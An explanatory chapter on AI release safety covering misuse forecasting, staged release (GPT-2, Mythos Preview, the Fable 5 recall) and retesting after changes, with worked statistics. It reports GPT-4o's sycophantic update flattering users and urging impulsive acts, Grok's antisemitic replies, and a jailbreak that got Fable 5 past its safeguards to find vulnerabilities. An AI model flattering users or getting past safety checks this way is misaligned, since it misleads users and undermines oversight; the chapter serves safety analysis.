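Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. A helpful-only version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote up to 100,000 queries for each. To save computation, the researchers mostly measured the probability of one harmful sentence or keyword. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86 per cent of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Forecasts of the single worst query, over a range of test sizes, were that close 72 per cent of the time.

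A simpler method that fitted a standard bell curve to all the scores underestimated the worst query's risk 72 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the extreme-value method. A developer should prefer overestimates here, since an underestimate could lead it to release a dangerous model.

A factor of ten is still a wide margin. If a developer forecasts that the worst query will succeed once in 1,000 attempts, the true figure could be once in 100, and about one forecast in seven would be off by more than a factor of ten. The forecast is also fitted to only ten scores, so another random set of test queries could change it noticeably. The experiments extrapolated to at most about a thousand times as many queries as the test used, but a popular product might receive millions of times as many.

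The most doubtful assumption is that test queries and real queries come from the same source. This was true by design in the experiments, because one model wrote both sets with the same instructions. But after release, attackers change their approach when a request fails, and ordinary users find new uses for the model. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing the test queries from past use or a small beta test, and updating the forecast as real queries arrive.

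## Releasing to a few users first

A small beta test is one form of staged release, in which a developer opens access to a system in steps and uses the results of each step to decide whether to take the next. In staged release, the last test before full deployment, customers rely on the system's answers for the first time.

Some failures can't appear before release. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, note that testing an agent from the user's request to the final outcome typically requires a deployed or nearly deployed environment, because the outcome includes the files the agent writes, the database entries it changes and the services it calls. They also find no widely accepted measure of when a set of agent tests is sufficient. A developer therefore cannot be sure its laboratory tests covered enough, and a staged release lets it find out while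 few people are exposed.

### Four steps to full release

| Step | What it can reveal for the first time | Who bears the risk | Result that should stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode: the model receives live requests, but its outputs have no effect | Delays, overloads and false alarms on today's traffic | Almost nobody, though a second system now reads users' messages | A blocked action that would have done serious damage |
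| Vetted users | What people do with the answers, and what happens next | The users, and anyone their work affects | Damage that the users cannot contain, or access by outsiders |
| A small share of traffic | How often the model fails ordinary users, compared with the old model | People who did not ask to take part | More failures than a limit set in advance |
| Everyone | Very rare failures, determined attackers and slow effects | The public | Harm serious enough to justify withdrawing the model |

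Unlike deployment simulation, shadow mode uses requests as they arrive, so it also tests the serving software under its real load. It still can't show what effects the new model's replies would have.

Vetted users fill that gap because they act on the model's answers. They can agree to the risk beforehand and report what goes wrong. Experts among them can also tell the developer whether an answer was correct, which is often the hardest thing to grade automatically.

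The developer next gives the new model to a few ordinary users. If the developer picks them at random, everyone else becomes a control group that uses the old model over the same days. A public holiday or a big news story then affects both groups equally, and the developer can attribute a difference in failure rates to the new model. Even after full release, the developer should keep the old model ready to restore, since later updates can introduce faults too.

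### How long the small trial should run

Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a day and the developer gives the new model 1 per cent of them, or 100,000. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations will happen once a day on average. The chance of seeing it at least once in three days is 1 − 0.99999³⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. This agrees with the 3/n bound, which puts the failure rate at no more than 1 in 100,000, with 95 per cent confidence, if 300,000 conversations pass without a failure.

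Somebody also has to notice a failure when it happens. If the monitor catches only a fifth of failures, the developer will see one every five days on average, and the chance of seeing any in three days falls to 1 − e^(−0.6), or about 45 per cent. The trial would have to run for 15 days to bring the chance back up to 95 per cent. A developer can estimate what share the monitor catches by mixing recorded failures into ordinary conversations and counting how many it flags.

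A small trial reduces the number of failures after the first detection, but not before it. With this monitor, five failures will happen on average by the time it catches one, whether that takes five days at 1 per cent of traffic or 72 minutes at 100 per cent. If staff then need a day to investigate and withdraw the model, about one more failure will happen in the trial, compared with about 100 in a full release.

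The developer also needs a stopping rule, which states before the trial how many failures are too many. Suppose it can accept one failure in a million conversations but not one in 100,000. With a perfect monitor, it could run the trial for three days and stop the release if it sees two or more failures. It would then stop the release by mistake about 4 per cent of the time at the acceptable rate, and correctly about 80 per cent of the time at the unacceptable rate. With the monitor that catches a fifth of failures, it would stop the release only about 12 per cent of the time at the unacceptable rate. The rule should also fix the length of the trial, because a developer who can end it at any time will tend to do so when the results happen to look good.

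### GPT-2 in 2019

Staged release of language models began with OpenAI's GPT-2, which wrote coherent paragraphs. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI held back the full model for nine months because it feared the model would be used for fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. OpenAI released a version with 124 million parameters in February 2019, then versions with 355 million in May and 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

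These stages varied the size of the model, not the number of users. Anyone could download the small version from the first day. Like testing an early checkpoint, this can miss misuse, because people who would misuse a stronger model may have no use for a weak one. The closest OpenAI came to a vetted-user step was its agreements with four research organisations. Cornell University, for example, studied how easily machine-written disinformation fools people, and the University of Texas at Austin studied how well statistical methods can detect the model's text.

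OpenAI also watched online forums for signs of misuse. It found some discussion of it, mostly among people who understood little of the technology, but no large-scale misuse. Solaiman and colleagues concede that this monitoring would probably miss a government or another well-resourced group. Meanwhile, students at two universities had replicated GPT-2, and one group had published its version, so OpenAI could no longer keep such a model from anyone determined to get one.

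*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes OpenAI's delay as an attempt to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. Nobody can tell how much misuse the delay prevented, because OpenAI found so little after any of the releases.

### Mythos Preview and its vetted users

OpenAI delayed GPT-2 as a general precaution. The commentary *Claude Mythos* contrasts this with Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to restrict Claude Mythos Preview because of a specific danger. In a few weeks of testing, the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities that the software's makers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the security-focused system OpenBSD, was 27 years old.

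Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that Mythos Preview would go to defenders first. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. It did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. It wanted to release models of the same class eventually, and intended to test new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model first.

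The restriction failed on the day of the announcement, when a few members of a private online forum gained access to the model, according to Arab News' *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Fortune (2026) adds that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group used leaked information about the company's past practices to guess where to find the model. The group reportedly did not use it for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's systems. Vetting the 50 or so partners was not enough because contractors could also reach the model.

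By 22 May, the partners and Anthropic had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026). The most detailed figures come from the company's own scan of over 1,000 open-source projects, where the model reported 6,202 flaws it rated high or critical. Human reviewers, mostly at independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of these. They confirmed 90.6 per cent as real but only 62.4 per cent as high or critical, which means the model rated some flaws too severely.

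The most useful lesson was that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to getting people to fix them. Of 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers, only 75 had patches. This was partly because the usual 90 days for a fix had not yet passed, but some maintainers, many of them volunteers, also asked the company to slow down. A laboratory test can measure how many flaws a model finds, but it took a trial with real software projects to reveal this bottleneck.

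### What Epoch AI's review found

While access was restricted, most outsiders could not check Anthropic's claims, a complaint Marcus relays in *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* One exception was the UK government's AI Security Institute, which reported a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

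In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) compiled the public evidence. It treated finding a vulnerability and exploiting one as separate skills. For exploitation, it combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend (90 per cent interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

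Some people had seen no notable difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI traced part of the confusion to some testers having used an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which was very close to GPT-5.5, instead of the much stronger version that the partners received. As with o1, the conclusion depended on which version the testers used.

The evidence on finding vulnerabilities was less clear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of publicly recorded high and critical flaws was 142 per cent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But spending on the search had also risen sharply, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. In curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage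 in this area probably lay more in raising fewer false alarms and better identifying which flaws mattered.

Anthropic could have measured how much of the increase came from Mythos Preview by giving a control group of partners its previous model with the same budget. Such a comparison is harder to justify when a model is restricted to the users who need it most, because the control group would have to go without the better tool.

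### Fable 5 and the missing step

On 2 June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said that Anthropic had not yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release and knew of no other developer that had. A week later, the company released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that the partners got the less restricted Claude Mythos 5.

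Anthropic had made two main changes for the wider release. It added the classifiers that divert prompts to Opus 4.8. These covered hacking, most of biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities, and they triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. The company also began keeping all traffic for 30 days, even from business customers, to investigate attacks spread over many requests. Before launch, outsiders had spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, though the UK institute had made progress towards one in a brief first test.

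These are substantial measures, and the decisive results may have arrived in that last week. But Anthropic had not published a standard for "strong enough", so outsiders could not tell whether the safeguards had improved or the company had lowered its requirements.

The earlier trial could not settle this either, because the partners had tested a predecessor of the model, mostly on the security work that Fable 5's classifiers now block. Anthropic could learn about the danger from them, but little about how the safeguards would perform with ordinary users. Some customers tried Fable 5 early, but Anthropic mentions no trial on a small random share of traffic in its account of the launch. The model went from a few hundred organisations at most to a service with, by Anthropic's count, hundreds of millions of users. Anthropic did give subscribers access in stages, but it did so to manage demand.

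### The recall

Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. A script that Willison (2026) ran to send the model a greeting every minute got its first error at 9:59 p.m. A company can therefore withdraw a hosted model worldwide in under five hours.

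The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this posed no special danger because every other model the company tried, including the small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but most of those models were public, so others could repeat the test.

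Anthropic trained another classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also flags harmless programming requests more often. Access then returned to a set of US organisations on 26 June and to the public on 1 July.

Anthropic objected that a general standard of recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would stop all new releases. That is probably right, since no developer can prevent every jailbreak. But nobody had agreed beforehand on what would justify a recall, so each side applied its own rule. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale with several of its partners. It rates a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how little effort it needs and how easily others could find it. The Amazon technique would presumably score low on at least the first two.

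The first criterion is weak as a stopping rule because it compares each jailbreak with the tools already available, which improve with every release. Each model in a series could be only slightly more dangerous than what came before, so none would trigger a recall, even if the last was far more dangerous than the first. Adding a fixed limit would prevent this.

Developers may never release the most dangerous abilities to all users. In October, Anthropic introduced three tiers of access that security professionals can apply for, and moved the Glasswing partners into one of them. Everyone else still gets the model with its safeguards on.

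### What a short trial can miss

Critics of staged release can point out that vetted users are unrepresentative. Glasswing's launch partners were mostly large companies with security teams, so their experience is weak evidence of what would happen at a small firm that takes months to install a patch. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposes that a neutral "staged release board" choose the early users. This would also help testers who fear that the developer will withdraw their access if they publish unflattering results. For ordinary use, releasing to a random share of traffic is a better way to make the early users representative, provided the developer doesn't skip that step.

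Random sampling will not reveal much deliberate misuse, because an attacker with a good method has good reason to save it until the model is open to everyone and the developer is watching less closely. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that methods for anticipating misuse remain immature and that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. A stopping rule may therefore not cover an important attack. Developers can pay skilled people to attack the system during the trial, and can also keep records to search when someone discovers a new technique. Harms that develop slowly are harder to detect. If a chatbot makes some users dependent on it over a year, a two-week trial will not show this, and the developer should not count the trial as evidence about dependence.

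Stopping rules also work only if the developer can stop. Stability AI planned to host its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on its own computers before releasing the weights. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release. Once people have copies, the developer can't recall them. Open weights have benefits that a hosted model may lack, such as letting researchers adapt a model to languages with few written texts. A developer who wants those benefits can still use all four steps with a hosted version before publishing the weights. Publishing the weights then needs a stricter gate than any of the others because no later step can correct it.

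Finally, a trial puts people at risk without their consent. An immediate full release would expose the same people and many more, which is a good reason to prefer a trial to a full release, but not to further laboratory tests. Developers can tell the users they pick and let them switch back to the old model, though this makes the sample slightly less random. Third parties have no such choice. Some of the volunteers who asked Anthropic to slow down had not signed up for Project Glasswing but received its findings anyway. If even one case of severe harm to outsiders would be unacceptable, a smaller trial is not enough, and the developer has to rule out that failure before involving any real users.

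## Deciding when a changed system must be tested again

Developers keep changing a system after releasing it to everyone. They retrain the model, edit the system prompt, move to new chips and sell versions that work longer on each answer. After each change, people use a configuration slightly different from the one that passed the gates, so someone has to decide which of the old test results still apply.

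Engineers have a simple rule that a test result lapses when a change affects the function tested. US aviation law contains a version of it, the Changed Product Rule. According to JATR (2019), an international panel of aviation authorities, a manufacturer that alters an approved aircraft must show that the changed areas, and any areas the change affects, meet the safety regulations. It doesn't have to show this for the rest of the aircraft. The difficulty is knowing what a change affects.

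### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX's larger engines made it less stable than earlier 737s in some situations, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS originally worked only at higher speeds, in conditions that airline pilots rarely meet, and moved the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, a year before the aircraft was certified, test pilots found that the aircraft handled badly near a stall at lower speeds. Boeing's managers approved a redesign that let MCAS act at those speeds too and move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, about four times as far. These figures come from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation.

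Boeing did not consistently update its safety assessments to reflect the redesign. It had judged that an unintended activation was not hazardous enough to need a second sensor, so MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. In both crashes that followed, which killed 346 people, a faulty reading from that sensor set off MCAS repeatedly, more than 20 times on the first flight. The redesign was not the only cause, since a Boeing test pilot had found an unintended activation "catastrophic" in a simulator in 2012, before the redesign.

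Boeing replied that it told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about the redesign repeatedly, and that FAA staff saw the new version in flight tests. That may well be true. According to Courthouse News, a government watchdog found that FAA staff involved in flight tests knew of the change, but the certification engineers and the people who approved pilot training, whose earlier conclusions depended on the old design, said they did not. The Nation Thailand's *Boeing minimized to FAA the importance of flight control system, report finds* adds that some of the final flight tests, in late 2016, still used the older, weaker version.

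The DOT Office of Inspector General concluded that Boeing and the FAA had nevertheless followed the established process. JATR found that the Changed Product Rule worked for separate changes but did not adequately address their cumulative effects, or how a change interacts with the rest of the aircraft and its crew. JATR recommended evaluating every change for its effect on the whole aircraft, in more depth when that effect is greater. AI developers have even more reason to do this, because a language model has few internal partitions to contain the effects of a change.

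### An update to the weights

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One rewarded the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. JATR described this kind of cumulative effect.

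Testing the combined model did not reveal the problem either. The results of OpenAI's offline tests, which it runs before any user sees a model, generally looked good, but none of its launch tests measured sycophancy. The company then tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. People often like to be agreed with, so this trial was unlikely to reveal the problem. A larger trial with the same measures would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

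Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update because of positive signals from users. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and promised to block a launch over behaviour problems even when the only evidence is a tester's judgement. The promise may matter more than the tests, because an experienced tester can notice a problem that nobody has thought to measure.

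### A change to the system prompt

A developer can change a system prompt in minutes without touching the weights. In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that a change to some of the surrounding code on the night of 7 July had brought back a set of old instructions. They stayed live for 16 hours, until xAI disabled the chatbot. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* also reports that the company blamed the prompt and not the underlying model.

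xAI's staff experimented with the instructions and traced the behaviour to three lines, which instructed Grok to speak bluntly without fear of offending "politically correct" people, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. None mentions extremism, so a reviewer might easily have approved them. A test of ordinary questions could also have missed the problem, because much of the harm appeared only when Grok answered posts that were already extreme.

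According to xAI, nobody had intended to change the instructions, so a rule requiring tests whenever someone edits the prompt would not have helped. A more reliable check compares the full text that reaches the model with the text testers approved, and stops the release if they differ.

Anthropic had a milder problem in April 2026, when it tried to make its models less wordy in Claude Code, its programming tool. It instructed them to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Anthropic had tested the new prompt for weeks, and scores did not fall on any of the tests it ran. According to *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, staff later ran a broader set of tests, removing lines of the prompt to see what effect each one had. One of these tests showed a 3 per cent drop for two models, and Anthropic removed the instruction four days after shipping it.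 The company now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt.

### A change to the serving software

Between August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's serving software made some of Claude's answers worse, though the weights had not changed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* gives the details:

- From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8 per cent of the model's requests at first. After a routine change in how Anthropic spread the load, the share reached 16 per cent in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30 per cent of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.
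- From 25 August, a wrong setting on one type of chip occasionally made very unlikely tokens probable, so an English answer might suddenly contain Thai or Chinese characters.
- Also in late August, new code for choosing tokens exposed a hidden bug in a compiler, the program that translates code for the chips. The software sometimes discarded the most probable token. An earlier workaround had been masking the bug, and engineers removed it because they thought they had fixed the cause.

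Anthropic's benchmarks did not detect the damage, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Each fault also produced different symptoms on different platforms, so users' complaints looked like random variation.

A fault that affects few requests is very hard to detect in an average score. Suppose a model normally gets 80 per cent of a benchmark right, and misrouting a request lowers its chance of success by 20 points. If 0.8 per cent of requests are misrouted, the overall score falls by only 0.16 points. Testers would need about a million questions before the change and another million after it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that drop. If 16 per cent were misrouted, they would need about 2,600 each time. But if they tested each group of servers directly, the faulty group would score 60 per cent, and about 80 questions per group would be enough. Testers should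 therefore test every kind of server separately, and keep doing so after launch, because a later change in routing can make a small fault much larger. Anthropic now plans to run quality tests continuously on its production systems.

Staff may also use a different build from customers. In March 2026, a bug in Claude Code repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, which made Claude forgetful. Code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff did not catch the bug. It was hard to reproduce partly because an unrelated experiment was running only inside the company. Anthropic has promised that more of its staff will use the exact public build.

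When a model's weights are public, several companies may host copies of it, each with its own serving software. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) sent the same prompts to hosted copies of four Llama models and to Meta's released weights, then tested whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same distribution. Of 31 hosted copies, 11 gave detectably different answers. If each test had a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, chance alone would explain only one or two of these. Meta's own test results may not apply to those 11 copies, although their answers are not necessarily worse or more dangerous. The method needs only the text of the answers, so customers can use it too.

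### A variant with more compute

OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and the more expensive GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March 2026, but published a system card only for Thinking. The forum post *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* argued that Pro was probably the best system in the world for many tasks relevant to catastrophic risk, yet had no published safety tests. One of its authors noticed the gap by accident, after spending $6,000 to run biology tests on the previous Pro version instead of the cheaper model. On questions about scientific figures, that version did about as well without tools as Claude Opus 4.6 did with them.

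A commenter replied that Pro probably uses the same weights as Thinking, with a scaffold that produces several lines of reasoning and picks the best. On this view, OpenAI's tests should already have shown that the model is safe with any scaffold, including a malicious one. The corrected post says that Pro is probably scaffolding and that OpenAI had released such versions without their own system cards since at least o3-pro, but it maintains that the whole system still needs testing because it can do more than the model alone.

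OpenAI's presumed argument is sound only if testers gave Thinking at least as much help as Pro's scaffold provides. OpenAI has not always relied on this argument. It tested the Pro version of GPT-5 on biology because the model was close to a threshold and parallel compute might raise its score, and it later did the same for GPT-5.5 Pro. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI privately ran similar tests on GPT-5.4 Pro.

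More compute may also weaken a safety result. If a model complies with a forbidden request once in 1,000 attempts, ten parallel attempts will include at least one compliant answer about 1 per cent of the time. Whether the user sees that answer depends on how the scaffold chooses among the ten, which a test of single answers cannot measure.

A developer can avoid some of this work by testing the strongest setting first. The model described in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) runs with little reasoning in the product, but OpenAI tested its hacking ability at a very high reasoning setting and used that result to apply the safeguards for High capability. If a model cannot do something dangerous with a lot of compute, it is unlikely to manage it with less. This argument does not apply to quality or refusals, which may get worse when a model has less time to reason. Claude Code users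 complained in March 2026 when Anthropic lowered the default reasoning setting, and the company reversed the change after about a month.

### What to retest after each kind of change

The table applies the engineering rule to AI systems. A lapsed result is still useful as a baseline, but it is no longer enough to pass a gate.

| Type of change | Results that still hold | Results that lapse | Smallest adequate retest |
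|---|---|---|---|
| New post-training | Tests of outside classifiers on recorded conversations | All results on the model's ability and behaviour | The full automated set on the final combined version, capability tests near any threshold, expert testing and a small random trial |
| System prompt | Ability measured on a helpful-only model without the prompt | Refusals, tone, honesty and tool use in the product | A broad set of tests with the old and new prompts, on every model that uses them, including long and hostile conversations |
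| New tool or permission | Results for sessions in which the tool is off | Limits on what the agent can do, reach or leak | Attacks through the new tool, and capability tests on tasks it could help with |
| Serving software, chips or compressed weights | All results, once testers have shown that the outputs match | All results, until then | A comparison of token probabilities on every kind of server, then a broad sample of old tests |
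| More compute per answer | Evidence that the model can do a task | Evidence that it cannot, and resistance to attack | Capability tests near any threshold, and a sample of refusal tests, at the highest setting on sale |
| Less compute per answer | Evidence that the model cannot do a dangerous task | Quality and refusals | Quality and refusal tests at the new setting |
| Classifier or other outside safeguard | Ability without safeguards | Resistance of the product to misuse | Known attacks, new attacks by skilled people, and a count of harmless requests blocked |

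### Comparing two versions

The second row of the table calls for comparing an old prompt with a new one. Suppose a developer runs the same 1,000 test requests with both prompts, keeps the rest of the configuration fixed, and has one grader mark all the answers without knowing which prompt produced them. The system fails on 30 requests with the old prompt and 45 with the new one.

If the testers treated these as two separate samples, they could not be confident of a difference, because the chance of a gap at least this large between equally good versions would be about 8 per cent. But they used the same requests for both versions, so they can learn more by comparing each pair of answers. Suppose both versions fail on 20 requests, the new version alone fails on another 25, and the old version alone fails on another 10.

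McNemar's test uses only the 35 requests on which the versions disagree. If the versions were equally likely to fail, each disagreement would be like a coin toss. With b failures by the new version alone and c by the old version alone, where b is the larger, the chance of a split at least this uneven in either direction is

p = 2 × Σ C(b + c, k) / 2^(b + c), summed over k from b to b + c

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For b = 25 and c = 10, p is about 0.017, so the new prompt has probably made the system worse. The removal of single lines, as at xAI and Anthropic, can then show which instruction is responsible.

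A result that is not statistically significant is harder to interpret. OpenAI used an exact version of McNemar's test to compare GPT-5.5 Instant with its predecessor on difficult requests in eight categories of forbidden content. The new model did worse in six, but the difference was significant in only two, gore and sexual content. OpenAI called the others comparable, including hate, where unsafe answers rose from 9.6 to 17.3 per cent. When a category contains few requests, even a large increase can fail to be significant.

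For a safety decision, the developer should instead decide beforehand how large an increase it could accept, then check whether the data rule out anything larger. With N requests, the 95 per cent interval for the increase is approximately

(b − c)/N ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/N) / N

Suppose that 12 of the 1,000 requests fail only with the new prompt and 10 fail only with the old one. McNemar's test shows no significant difference, but the confidence interval for the change in failure rate runs from a fall of 0.7 percentage points to a rise of 1.1. If the developer can accept a rise of at most 1 point, the new prompt has not yet passed. With 4,000 requests and the same proportions, the upper end of the interval would be about 0.7 points, and the new prompt would pass.

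Testers who examine many categories will also get false alarms. With eight independent tests at the 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 34 per cent even if nothing has changed. The safest response to a warning in a single category is to run more requests in that category before releasing the change.

Detecting a rise in rare failures takes far more data. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 10 to 20 failures per 100,000 conversations, testers would need about 235,000 conversations for each version. They could get that many by replaying past conversations. Both versions should answer the same ones, because OpenAI found in its forecasting work that misbehaviour rates vary from week to week even when the model stays the same.

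### What the rules require

The EU's Code of Practice requires a company to document its safety assessment of each covered model in a Model Report. Under its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI will revise a report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification for considering the model's risks acceptable. The framework's examples are a material change in the model's capabilities through further post-training, new uses or integrations that materially increase the risk, and a serious incident. OpenAI also records in advance the foreseeable conditions under which its justification might no longer hold, so staff can check a change against them.

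Under the Code, if a deliberate change makes a revision necessary, the company must complete the new assessment before putting the changed model on the market. OpenAI also considers every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It will consider an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code.

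The last exemption lets a company rely on its assessment of an earlier model. In outline, the Code requires that the company foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, that the new model scores at most negligibly higher than the earlier one on quick capability tests, and that the company knows of no other difference likely to increase the risk. These conditions are sensible for a smaller or cheaper copy of a model that has passed a full assessment. They protect less well against changes in behaviour, which a capability test will not reveal and the company may not know about.

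Between full assessments, OpenAI "may" run lighter tests when it releases an updated model or has reason to think the risk has changed, but it does not firmly commit to doing so.

These rules cover only severe harm. OpenAI's framework gives the example of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The rules would probably not have required new tests before the GPT-4o update, the return of Grok's old instructions or the changes to Claude's serving software. For most changes, the developer alone decides how much to retest.

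### Whether tiered retesting is enough

Developers can reasonably object that they cannot repeat every test after every change. Claude Code's version number rose from 2.1.101 on 10 April 2026 to 2.1.116 on 20 April, an average of more than one release a day. If a developer gave outside testers the Code of Practice's 20 business days after each edit, it would need about a month to release a fix for a dangerous fault, so full retesting could make users less safe.

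The objection is much weaker for new weights. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in its first year, or about one every ten weeks. A company could run a full set of tests at that pace.

The obvious compromise is tiered retesting, in which small changes get quick tests and large ones get the full set. This works only if someone puts each change in the right tier, and the people who know a change best often want to ship it. In 2013, Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring "greater certification and training impact". Boeing denies hiding MCAS and says it repeatedly told regulators that the system was new. Even so, AI developers would be wise to let someone outside the product team choose the tier, and to use the more demanding tier when in doubt.

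A small edit can have a large effect, so developers can also use the quick test to check whether they put a change in the right tier. If the new version's answers differ from the previous version's more than expected, they can move the change up a tier. The quick test should cover behaviour as well as ability.

Small changes can add up. If each of ten updates makes a system 0.7 points worse, and the developer accepts any drop under 1 point, all ten will pass and the system will be 7 points worse. The 737 MAX was the twelfth derivative of an aircraft first certified in 1967. Developers can prevent this drift by comparing each version with the last one that passed a full assessment, not only with the one it replaces. They also need to repeat the full assessment on a fixed schedule, whatever the quick tests show.

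With those additions, a developer can estimate the remaining risk. Suppose it makes 50 changes a quarter, each with a 1 per cent chance of introducing a serious fault, and the quick test catches 80 per cent of such faults. About one fault will get past the quick test every ten quarters. If a full assessment at the end of each quarter always finds these faults, each will be live for about six weeks on average.

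Six weeks may be acceptable for a fault that makes answers worse, since the developer can restore the old version (OpenAI's full rollback of GPT-4o took about a day). Six weeks would be too long for a fault that helps someone make a weapon, or for a change to weights that anyone can download. The tier should therefore depend on both how likely a change is to cause a fault and how much harm the fault could do before anyone reversed it.
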